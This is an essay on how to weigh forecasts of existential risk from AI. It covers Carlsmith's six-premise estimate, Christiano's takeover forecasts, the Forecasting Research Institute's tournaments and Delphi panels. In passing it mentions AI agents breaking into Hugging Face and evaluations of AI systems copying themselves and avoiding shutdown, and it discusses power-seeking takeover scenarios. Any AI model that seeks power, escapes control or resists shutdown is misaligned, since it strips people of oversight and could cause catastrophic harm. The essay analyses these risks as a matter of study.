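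People disagree about whether authority more often gets too much credit or too little. In a comment under *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Yudkowsky wrote that people usually give it too much when they can partly evaluate the arguments themselves. Seventeen years later, another commenter replied that much of the public now gives it too little. He argued that popular cranks win debates against experts because audiences wrongly believe they can follow the technical points. Someone who checks only parts of an argument may miss a single flaw that ruins it.

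An argument that AI poses an existential risk usually combines steps that require different kinds of knowledge. Many people can form a sensible view on whether companies would delay a profitable product because of a safety worry, but far fewer can judge whether a training method would produce a system that seeks power. A listener could rely on her own judgment about the companies and defer to a specialist about the training, but only if the speaker has presented the two steps separately.

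### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, separated them more carefully than almost anyone before him. He was then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. His argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power over people would let them do. He calls these APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". Each probability below assumes that the premises above it are true.

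| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
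| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the total to 5%. As with Ruth's two-step forecast, anyone who disagrees with one step can replace it and multiply again. A reader in late 2026 might be 95% sure, instead of 65%, that APS systems will be feasible by 2070:

95% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% = 7.5%

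She has taken account of five years of AI progress without reconsidering whether humanity could recover from a trillion-dollar disaster. She may still want to adjust the 40% for the difficulty of alignment, because Carlsmith arrived at it partly by reasoning that fifty years is a long time to make progress, and researchers won't have had that long if the systems arrive in 2028.

Critics can also look for mistakes in the stated reasons. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) disputes the idea that agents with very different goals would tend to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. He argues that the case for AI catastrophe needs a strong version of this claim, and that none of the leading defences establishes it. A reader who agreed might lower the 40% for the difficulty of alignment to 10%, which would bring the total to 1.3%. Another might think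 Thorstad is wrong and keep the 40%, but both would know what they disagreed about.

Carlsmith's explanations also help a listener avoid counting the same evidence twice. He bases his 65% on investigations by Open Philanthropy and on expert opinion. If her forecast of AI progress comes from those investigations, his figure shouldn't change it. He also thanks Hubinger and Christiano for their input, and admits that the people he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for being worried about it. So a listener who has already raised her estimate because of Hubinger has less reason to raise it again because of Carlsmith.

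The premises also show conditions that readers can't see from the 5% alone. The figure covers only catastrophes in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have, so it excludes, for example, a dictator using obedient AI to rule forever. A commenter on the *draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI* warned that a narrow definition like this lowers the estimate and may falsely reassure readers unless the author also discusses the wider risk. The figure also accounts for a 35% chance that APS systems won't be feasible by 2070. If they are feasible by then, the risk is about 8% (5.1% divided by 65%).

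Readers can also see what would change Carlsmith's mind. He writes that he would be much less worried, at least for the next half-century, if he learned that one of the premises was false. He gives a 35% chance that AI systems won't do a trillion dollars of damage, partly because he expects a good number of smaller incidents first and thinks people may respond to them. A reader who sees such incidents happen and thinks the response inadequate therefore knows to raise the chance of that much damage above 65%.

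In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he didn't give new figures for the premises. The revision is close to a bare estimate, although the old table still gives some idea of what it involved. Even if he had become certain that APS systems would be feasible and that people would have strong incentives to build them, the product would be only 9.9% with his other figures unchanged. He must therefore have become more worried about a later step, or have included something for catastrophes outside the six premises. (In 2021 he had said that he would probably add a percentage point or two for those.) He has since moved to Anthropic, as he explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. The move might affect how far a listener trusts his ">10%", but it doesn't affect the multiplication in the table.

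### Do more premises mean a lower number?

One objection to this method is that splitting an event into more steps tends to lower the final probability. If a cautious forecaster never gives any step more than 90%, his final probability can't exceed about 53% with six steps, 35% with ten, or 12% with twenty, whatever the steps are about. Carlsmith raises this problem and refers to Yudkowsky, who named it the "Multiple Stage Fallacy".

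Forecasters may also fail to fully imagine a world in which the earlier premises have come true. If AI systems had already sought power and done a trillion dollars of damage, the world would be very different from today's, and a forecaster who pictures today's institutions coping with it will probably be too optimistic. The catastrophe could also happen even if some premises were false, so the product is only a lower bound. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought that figure was much too low.

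As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, to which he gave probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. Their product is 4.6%, again about 5%. He concedes that this is weak evidence, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. His better defence is that forecasting the conclusion directly has the opposite fault, because it can hide how many things have to happen when an event does require many.

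His total is unstable. When he used low and high estimates for the premises, it ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. So multiplying the premises shouldn't make anyone much more confident in 5% than a careful guess would. It is useful because it sets out individual claims that someone like Soares or Thorstad can dispute.

### Christiano's coin flip

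In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano gives reasons and an explicit condition but does no such multiplication. By "takeover" he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them, including the US president, would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. This doesn't require anyone to die, though he thinks it reasonably likely that many people would. In the transcript that Christiano and Wiblin published, he says that he has no quantitative model of the risk and no reference class, or set of similar past events whose frequency he could use. Any number is therefore a subjective opinion, including his own "coin flip" estimate of the risk in an all-out race to build AI.

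Because he states the condition, listeners can combine his view of AI with their own view of politics. Suppose two people accept the coin flip and also think the risk would be 10% if companies went more slowly (an invented figure, as he gives none for that case). One thinks there is a 90% chance that companies will race, and gets an overall risk of 46%. The other thinks there is a 30% chance, and gets 22%. Their estimates differ only because they disagree about what companies and governments will do.

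His main reason for urgency is recursive self-improvement, which also worries Hubinger. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he cited a test of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. The share that AI systems completed acceptably had risen from under 2% to around 40% in a year. He also argued that AI had advanced mathematics more in October than people had in the previous decade. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he inferred the same could happen in machine learning. He granted that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on scarce computing power, but pointed out that companies are investing far more in automating it.

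A listener can accept everything Christiano said about mathematics and still reject that inference. An engineer who spends most of her week waiting for experiments to finish might reasonably think that computing power will hold back research however clever the systems become. Zvi Mowshowitz broadly shares Christiano's alarm, but in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* he picks out another step that he thinks many people doubt. Christiano believes that if far more capable systems did what OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face break-in, humanity might not recover. Mowshowitz lists several ways such an incident could end better. For example, the AI might get its reward and stop seeking further control, or people might notice in time.

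Christiano's reasons also help explain how his estimates changed during the autumn. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) says he has long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, September 9, 2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three. In November he told Patel that the risk of takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, took this to mean about 10%.

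From the numbers alone, his estimate seems to have more than doubled in ten weeks. But Infobae also reports that the probability he gives to a sustained acceleration of AI progress had risen from 50% to about two thirds over two months. If the whole risk depended on acceleration and nothing else had changed, that would raise his estimate by a third, from 4% to 5.3%. Perhaps he had also come to expect the acceleration sooner, or to think it more dangerous. Or his estimate may have risen less than the headline suggests, since "more like 10%" might cover 5%, which is half of 10% but five times 1%. An interviewer could ask him about the gap between 5.3% and 10%.

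### Reasons invented after the number

The reasons a speaker gives may never have had much to do with his number. In another comment under Yudkowsky's essay, a reader named Robin objected that the arguments people present are often only a small part of what convinced them. A forecaster can choose a total by feel and then find premises to fit. With six premises, this takes very little adjustment. Few readers would object to raising any of Carlsmith's first five probabilities by a tenth of its value, so that 40% becomes 44% and 65% becomes 71.5%, but raising all five takes the total from 5.1% to 8.3%.

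An argument is just as sound if its author thought of it after choosing a number. If Thorstad is right about power-seeking, he is right whether Carlsmith began with the premises or with the 5%. But the order matters to a reader deciding how much to trust a forecaster's number. The reader can ask the forecaster how far it would fall if a particular step turned out to be false. If they say it wouldn't change, that step isn't supporting the number. If they say the same of every step, the reader is left with a bare estimate.

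### Persuasive arguments for false conclusions

Stated reasons can also mislead by being too persuasive. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander (2013) describes a friend who complained that people lack the basic skill of believing arguments, meaning that they hear a valid argument and still don't accept its conclusion. Alexander agreed at first, then decided that the skill would be terrible to have. In the Slate Star Codex version, he says that he could easily out-argue the average uneducated person, and that if such people believed whatever they couldn't refute, they would believe anything he told them.

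Suppose a skilled advocate would convince a listener 90% of the time if AI were going to kill everyone, and 80% of the time if it weren't. Being convinced then has a likelihood ratio of 1.125, so a listener who started at 2% should move to about 2.2%, however compelling she found the argument. She might learn more from the same speaker's forecast alone, if she trusted his judgment and knew that she was easy to persuade.

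But she can change the ratio by looking up the references, as Arthur did, or by reading the best critic she can find and seeing whether the argument holds up. If, after such checks, the argument would still convince her 80% of the time when its conclusion is true and only 20% of the time when it's false, the ratio is 4, and she should move to 7.5%. If she refused to be moved by any argument, she would also ignore the correct ones. Alexander's advice suits someone who can't check the argument, which is everyone's position when a forecast comes without reasons.

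### Knowledge that is hard to state

Some people may know more than they can explain. Yudkowsky's concession about thirty years of experience applies to a researcher who has watched many models in training and senses that the newest ones are harder to control, but can't explain why. If the researcher had to justify every part of his estimate, he might leave out the part he knew best and give a worse number.

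If a forecaster gives no reasons, listeners could check whether his past forecasts came true, though nobody can have a record of correctly predicting human extinction. Even if he can't explain his intuition, he can give his baseline, state the conditions of his forecast and describe an observation that would lower his estimate.

Confidential knowledge is a different problem, because the speaker could explain himself but isn't free to. Christiano complained in Toronto that companies hold the most important information. He said that three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, had spent weeks studying private data at Anthropic and had reached a conclusion similar to his about the pace of progress, but hadn't been able to publish the results. In his interview with Patel a few days later, he could cite a public conclusion from METR and Anthropic that the private data agreed with the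 public tests, in which AI progress had roughly doubled in speed over the previous six to twelve months.

Outsiders still can't examine the data, but they have learned something about one identifiable step from people who don't work for the company. This may be enough for a private person, though a government that must justify its decisions publicly may need more. A listener can also use what she has learned to work out how much of the secret evidence is new to her. Mowshowitz thought METR had found what anyone following the public trends and the remarks of laboratory staff should have expected. If he is right, a listener who already believed those trends should barely change her beliefs, while one who had dismissed them because she thought the tests were unreliable has more reason to take them seriously.

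## Do forecasters agree once they exchange reasons?

If reasons let a listener check a speaker's number, we might expect two well-informed people who explain their forecasts to each other to end up with similar numbers. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved a theorem that seems to require this. If two people start from the same prior, and their current credences in a claim are common knowledge between them, those credences must be equal. (A fact is common knowledge if both know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end.) This holds even if they have quite different evidence and neither reveals any of it.

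### Agreement from numbers alone

For example, someone rolls a die where Anna and Ben can't see it, and both want to know whether it shows either a 3 or a 4. A referee tells Anna whether the number is in the lower half (1 to 3) or the upper half (4 to 6). He tells Ben whether it is at most 4. Each knows what sort of hint the other gets, but not the hint itself. The die shows a 1.

1. Anna has heard "lower half" and says 1/3. Ben learns nothing from this, because she would also say 1/3 if she had heard "upper half".
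2. Ben has heard "at most 4" and says 1/2.
3. Anna now knows that the die doesn't show a 5 or a 6. Her own hint had already ruled those out, so she says 1/3 again.
4. Ben works out that if she had heard "upper half", she would now be certain of a 4 and would have said 100%. She must have heard "lower half", so he moves to 1/3 too.

They exchanged only numbers, and Ben learned the most when Anna's number stayed the same. The economists John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that such exchanges always end in agreement after a limited number of steps if the number of possibilities is finite.

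People can agree on a probability without using all the evidence they have between them. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, Anna sees one and Ben sees the other, and each estimates the probability that both landed the same way. Both say 50%, so they agree immediately but learn nothing from each other. If they had told each other how their coins landed, both would have known the answer. Exchanging reasons can therefore convey information that exchanging probabilities doesn't, even between two perfect reasoners with the same prior.

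Real people rarely meet the theorem's conditions. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, a paper on groups in which any member can act alone, singles out the assumption of identical priors as a problem. It adds that obstacles to sharing data can also make it hard for people to establish their honest credences as common knowledge.

Both problems arise with AI risk. People start with different priors about how quickly the world can change. Someone who reads Hubinger's ">10%" doesn't know his exact credence, and Hubinger doesn't know the reader's at all. Ben could learn from Anna's silence because he knew exactly what would have made her change her credence. But when a forecaster hears the case for AI risk and doesn't change her credence, the person who made the case can't tell whether the forecaster has evidence against it, thinks it's weak or has stopped listening.

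So the theorem doesn't predict that forecasters of AI risk will agree. It implies that if they still disagree after a long exchange, at least one of its conditions has failed, and their reasons may help show which.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock co-founded, had forecasters exchange reasons on a large scale in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants, of whom 89 were experts on subjects such as AI or nuclear war and 80 were superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions that resolve within a few years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope was that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead them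 to converge on good predictions.

Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and later in mixed teams. Finally, they read another team's written work and could revise their forecasts again. The institute rewarded accurate predictions and rationales that made other people's predictions more accurate. Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 in time to reward it, so on long-run questions the institute rewarded people for predicting what other participants would forecast.

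Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that in four months of discussion, neither AI experts nor superforecasters materially changed the other group's forecasts. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The experts' median odds were about eight times the superforecasters'.

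They think this would be puzzling if the participants had been Bayesians carefully weighing arguments as evidence about the future. They find it less puzzling if people look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and do so more freely when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. As support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

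The overestimate does suggest a bias, since the participants had been discussing the question for months and had a reason to predict each other well. The pattern of extreme long-run forecasts is weaker evidence. A person who expects AI to become dangerous around 2045 should make ordinary forecasts for 2024, whether or not she is biased. The explanation also applies to people who are not worried, since a superforecaster who says 0.38% about 2100 is just as safe from embarrassment. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the groups did about equally well on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

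Scott Alexander suggested a simpler explanation. Many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction from AI before, and they had to discuss them alongside a dozen other questions. Even a clever person might need more than a couple of months of that to absorb the arguments.

### Eight weeks on one question

The institute's next project was a good test of Alexander's suggestion. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 22 people spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 on AI risk alone. The concerned group consisted of 11 domain experts, whom the institute found through staff at Open Philanthropy (which paid for the project) and the wider effective altruism community. The sceptical group consisted of nine superforecasters and two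 domain experts. Participants read background material, made forecasts, argued online and held video calls.

In this project, an existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept either the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below a million people. That definition leaves out a future in which AI systems permanently rule over billions of living people, which Christiano would call a takeover. The forecasts therefore aren't directly comparable with his or Carlsmith's.

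| Median answer | Concerned group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 31 | 80 |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI outperforms people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
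| AI has severe negative effects on humanity within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The gap between the medians narrowed from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. Some of that fall had little to do with the sceptics. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to give AI risk after the release of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

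Someone who moved from the sceptics' median of 0.10% to 0.12% would have multiplied their odds by 1.2, and someone who moved from 25% to 20% would have multiplied theirs by 0.75. These changes are small for eight weeks of argument, given that the concerned group's odds started about 330 times as high as the sceptics'.

Lack of effort or understanding is a poor explanation for the continued disagreement. The sceptics put in a median of 80 hours, which was plenty of time to reveal a serious gap in their knowledge of the arguments, and Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. However, the researchers had selected people who disagreed strongly, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters of the kind who had not been persuaded in the tournament, so 11 randomly chosen people might have been easier to persuade.

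### Questions that might change their minds

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates. Most would have an answer by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question by how much a participant would expect the answer to change their own estimate, and by how much it should narrow the gap between a concerned participant and a sceptic.

In one illustration of a fairly good crux, a concerned participant puts the risk at 25%. He sees a 20% chance of an event that would lower his estimate to 6.2%. If the event doesn't happen, his estimate will rise to 29.7%. For at least half of each group, the best question was at least 5–10% as informative as an oracle who told them whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe.

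Narrowing the gap was harder. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find by 2030 that an AI system had abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, reduce the gap between a typical concerned participant and a typical sceptic by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

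The number is so small partly because two people who agree about how likely each answer is can't expect the answer to bring them closer. Suppose a concerned forecaster is at 20% and a sceptic at 0.1%, and both think there is a 40% chance that METR will report such a finding (the figures are invented). If it does, the concerned forecaster will go to 35% and the sceptic to 0.19%. If it doesn't, they will go to 10% and 0.04%. The gap between them will be either 34.8 or 10 points, but its average is 0.4 × 34.8 + 0.6 × 10 = 19.9 points, the same as before.

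The gap can shrink on average only if the two sides give the finding different probabilities. If the sceptic gave it only a 10% chance, and would move to a forecast of 0.55% with the finding and 0.05% without it, then an observer who gave it a 25% chance would expect the gap to fall to about 16 points. But experts and superforecasters in the tournament often agreed about AI developments over the next few years, and where they agreed, they couldn't expect those short-term predictions to settle their dispute about 2100.

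The two groups were uncertain about different things. The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. The sceptics generally found theoretical arguments unpersuasive, but said they would respond to a real demonstration of the danger. Answers about progress in many AI capabilities and AI's effect on the economy wouldn't have changed either group's forecasts much, though these topics take up much of the public debate.

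Another highly informative question for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because participants trusted their peers to change their views only if something surprising had come to light. So participants were willing to learn from an unexplained change of mind, much as Ben learned from Anna, as long as it came from someone in their own group.

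### What the two groups still disagreed about

Both groups expected very capable AI this century, but they disagreed about what would follow and how soon. The concerned participants' median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 405 years earlier than the sceptics'.

The groups came much closer on the chance of severe harm over the next thousand years, with the concerned at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. But this question also covered more outcomes than the one about 2100. As well as extinction, it counted misalignment that halves the human population, and AI that causes average human well-being to fall below 4 out of 10. A sceptic could think extinction very unlikely in any century and still give a 30% chance to one of these outcomes. Because the period and the outcomes changed together, the figures can't show how much of the agreement came from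 the longer period, or whether the groups disagreed only about timing.

Besides the date, Rosenberg and colleagues identify disagreements about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond. Someone who knows only the two forecasts, 20% and 0.12%, can't identify any of these disagreements.

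The disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid human extinction unlikely. The concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, as when humans reached new continents and the large mammals there disappeared. They also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. These starting points are close to priors in the sense used in Aumann's theorem, and exchanging evidence about AI doesn't establish which one is right.

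*Why They Disagree*, a working paper on conversations about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast, reached a similar result. It sorts the speakers' premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones, and traces the disagreement about existential risk mainly to the causal ones. In particular, the speakers disagree about whether designers determine how a complex system behaves or its behaviour emerges in ways they didn't plan.

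Some of the sceptics called even a 1% risk high. One wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should get the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were far too high.

### Do sceptics simply not know the arguments?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) offers evidence that unfamiliarity matters more among AI experts in general. Field surveyed 111 of them, mostly academics, and asked how well they knew several terms from AI safety research. Only 21% knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Thorstad disputes it.

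People who knew AI safety terms were more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", 15% agreed that we can always just turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41% of everyone else. The more familiar people were with "instrumental convergence", the less they tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated (correlation −0.23). Field infers that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting its premises.

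A correlation of −0.23 is weak, since familiarity with the term accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers (the square of −0.23). The causation could also run the other way, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Safety researchers, about 9% of the sample, knew the terms best and were by far the most worried, and most of them came from a single fellowship programme. People can also accept an idea without knowing its name. In the sample, 51% agreed that advanced AI systems will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to the thesis of instrumental convergence.

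Field also ran an experiment, so the question of which came first doesn't arise. He randomly assigned participants to read one of four passages and asked for their opinions before and after. The passages were a piece by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who worries about alignment; a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner; Bill Joy's older warning about technology in general; and a *Wired* article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough for him to conclude that the passages had any effect.

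Only 87 people were left at that stage, about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. One excerpt is also unlikely to overturn an expert's view of her own field. He measured agreement with statements, not probabilities, so his results can't show how many percentage points an argument would move someone's estimate of the risk. Still, his results and the 80 hours that the sceptics spent in 2023 suggest that explaining the vocabulary of AI safety to more experts would not resolve most of the disagreement.

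### Panels that see each other's answers

Both of the institute's projects allowed open argument, in which a confident or famous person can have too much influence. A Delphi study avoids this by keeping the exchange anonymous. Experts answer the same questions in several rounds, and between rounds they see how the others answered and why.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, run in three rounds from September to November 2025. The chart that Scribner reproduced comes from this study. For each risk they knew about, experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2030. Before the later rounds, the experts saw charts of everyone's answers, along with the written reasons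 and summaries of those reasons.

Experts disagreed about whether AI could pursue its own goals against human wishes. One argued that by 2030 leading models could carry out engineering tasks of 40 to 80 hours on their own, enough for sustained cyberattacks on infrastructure. Others replied that AI has no goals of its own and that any harm would come from the human values in the model. This exchange would have exposed experts to the opposing view if they had not already encountered it.

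The paper's main text gives the experts' final answers but not how far they moved between rounds, so it doesn't show how much the reasons changed anyone's mind. Someone could work out the movement from the public data. But the survey filled in each expert's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave an estimate unchanged. An expert who didn't move may have considered the opposing reasons and rejected them, or may have kept the earlier answer without reconsidering it.

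At the end, experts largely agreed on who is most vulnerable to AI risks but still disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. They disagreed more about misalignment and dangerous capabilities than about risks with a history, such as cybercrime. Saeri and colleagues say their method "exposes rather than resolves" these disagreements. The average for dangerous capabilities was 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. This interval describes uncertainty about the average, so individual experts could have been much further apart.

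Experiments on questions with known answers can show whether people who change their estimates become more accurate, which none of these projects can show. The psychologists Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger published a series of such experiments in 2000. Participants estimated a quantity, saw someone else's estimate and could then revise their own. Taking the advice into account made them more accurate, but they gave it much less weight than their first answer. Yaniv and Kleinberger argue that they did so because people know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's.

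If they are right, giving people reasons should make them more willing to change their forecasts. Gene Rowe and George Wright found the opposite in an experiment published in 1996. Forecasters answered again after seeing other people's figures, other people's reasons or nothing at all. Those who saw reasons changed their answers less than the others did, but the changes they made tended to improve their accuracy. People who see only a number tend to drift towards the group whether or not it is right, and reasons may help them see when it is wrong.

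Delphi panels have a fairly good record. In a 1999 review, Rowe and Wright found 12 studies in which the panels were more accurate than a simple average of separate opinions, two in which they were less accurate, and two ties. Most of these studies used questions whose answers the researchers could check, such as facts that people could only estimate or events in the near future. The studies support the method in general, but they can't show that a panel's estimate for 2100 improves from round to round.

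### Does the failure to agree count against reasons?

Rowe and Wright's experiment gives a reason not to judge an exchange of reasons by how much people converge. The tournament's participants might well have finished closer together if they had seen only each other's medians. If the two groups in the 2023 project had treated each other as equals and taken the geometric mean of their initial odds, both would have finished at 1.8%. A plain average of their probabilities would have put both at about 12.6%. Either result would have looked like progress without revealing the 405 years between the groups' dates.

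But reasons do often change minds on other topics. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* builds on earlier work in which people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with an AI system, which answered their reasons with tailored evidence. Their belief fell substantially, and the drop lasted. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports how scholars looked back on such collaborations, which were mostly about disputes that an experiment could address. About 34% said that someone had updated their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. The arguments about AI extinction moved people very little by comparison.

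People on both sides understood the opposing case well enough to summarise it, and they weren't persuaded. This counts against the claim that the case for a high risk, or for a tiny one, is so strong that any reasonable person who understands it will accept it. A listener who finds either case overwhelming after an afternoon's reading should take this disagreement as evidence that she has missed something.

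The reasons can still be useful to her. She may not share either group's starting point, and knowing what they disagreed about lets her make an estimate that she couldn't have made from 20% and 0.12% alone. Suppose she puts the chance that AI will do severe harm within a thousand years at 35%, halfway between the two groups. Suppose also that she finds the sceptics' date of 2450 hard to believe after the progress of the past three years, and thinks that such harm, if it comes, is as likely to come before 2100 as after. That puts the risk of severe harm this century at 17.5%. Extinction is only part of that risk, so her figure for extinction should be lower.

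The institute has kept looking for questions that would divide the camps more usefully. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 questions whose answers would significantly change the interviewees' views on AI risk. Some of the answers are arriving early. The sceptics of 2023 said that they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, and the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 may qualify. If the institute asked the same 11 people for new estimates, it could learn whether the reasons they gave in 2023 were what kept their estimates low.

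## Which forecasters have earned trust without explanation?

If exchanging reasons doesn't settle whose estimate is right, a listener could ask whose estimates have been right before. People already do this with weather forecasts. Few of them could follow the physics behind a 70% chance of rain, but anyone can check whether it rains on about 70% of the days with that forecast. A forecaster is well calibrated if her percentages match how often the events happen. After a few years of daily forecasts, the public can trust her numbers without an explanation.

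### What a novice can check

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other when he has no opinions of his own that would help him. The novice might examine the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each of them, what other experts think of their competence (which their degrees and jobs partly reflect), their interests and biases, and their track records.

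An expert who gives only a conclusion withholds her arguments and also the evidence a novice could get from watching her debate, even if he only half understood it. If one expert rebuts every point against her and her opponent never rebuts hers, the novice has some reason to think that she knows more. He can't make this comparison when experts give only estimates, because there are no arguments to rebut.

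The other four kinds of evidence are still available, at least in principle. Agreement among experts is weak evidence if they are copying each other. Hubinger's job is a credential, since it shows that a leading AI company trusts him to run alignment research. But people mostly trust a credential because those who grant it have already earned trust. A medical degree reassures patients because earlier doctors' treatments visibly worked, and those doctors trained and examined the new ones. Nobody has yet shown that they can forecast AI catastrophes, so nobody is qualified to certify other forecasters.

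Goldman thinks a track record may be the novice's best evidence, and uses an eclipse to show how a novice could check one. In 2001, only someone with special knowledge could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. On that day, anyone there will be able to look up and see. If someone is repeatedly right about such things, the novice can infer that she has a special way of knowing them, even if he never learns what it is.

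Hubinger's forecast can't earn him trust in this way. If AI kills everyone by 2036, nobody will be left to give him credit. If it doesn't, that will be only weak evidence against his forecast, since even a 10% risk leaves a 90% chance of survival. Suppose a listener thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 10% or 1%. If AI hasn't killed everyone by 2036, she should lower her probability for the 10% figure only from 50% to 48%.

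Scoring forecasts of extinction is also biased, because anyone alive to check them can only see them resolve as "no". Someone who answers 0% every time will therefore have a perfect record. A useful record has to come from related questions whose answers are known.

### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

The 2022 tournament provides such a record, because its participants also forecast events over the following few years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares their forecasts with the outcomes of the first 38 questions to be resolved. The two groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probabilities both groups gave to what happened.

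| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The four outcomes are closely related, because language models improved faster than expected and this raised all four. If they count as a single surprise, they favour the experts' picture of AI by a factor of between two and four. Multiplying the ratios between the two columns would give about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the outcomes were unrelated.

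The experts' advantage disappeared on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Perhaps specialists tend to expect rapid progress in their own fields, and in these years that happened to be more accurate for language models than for hydrogen.

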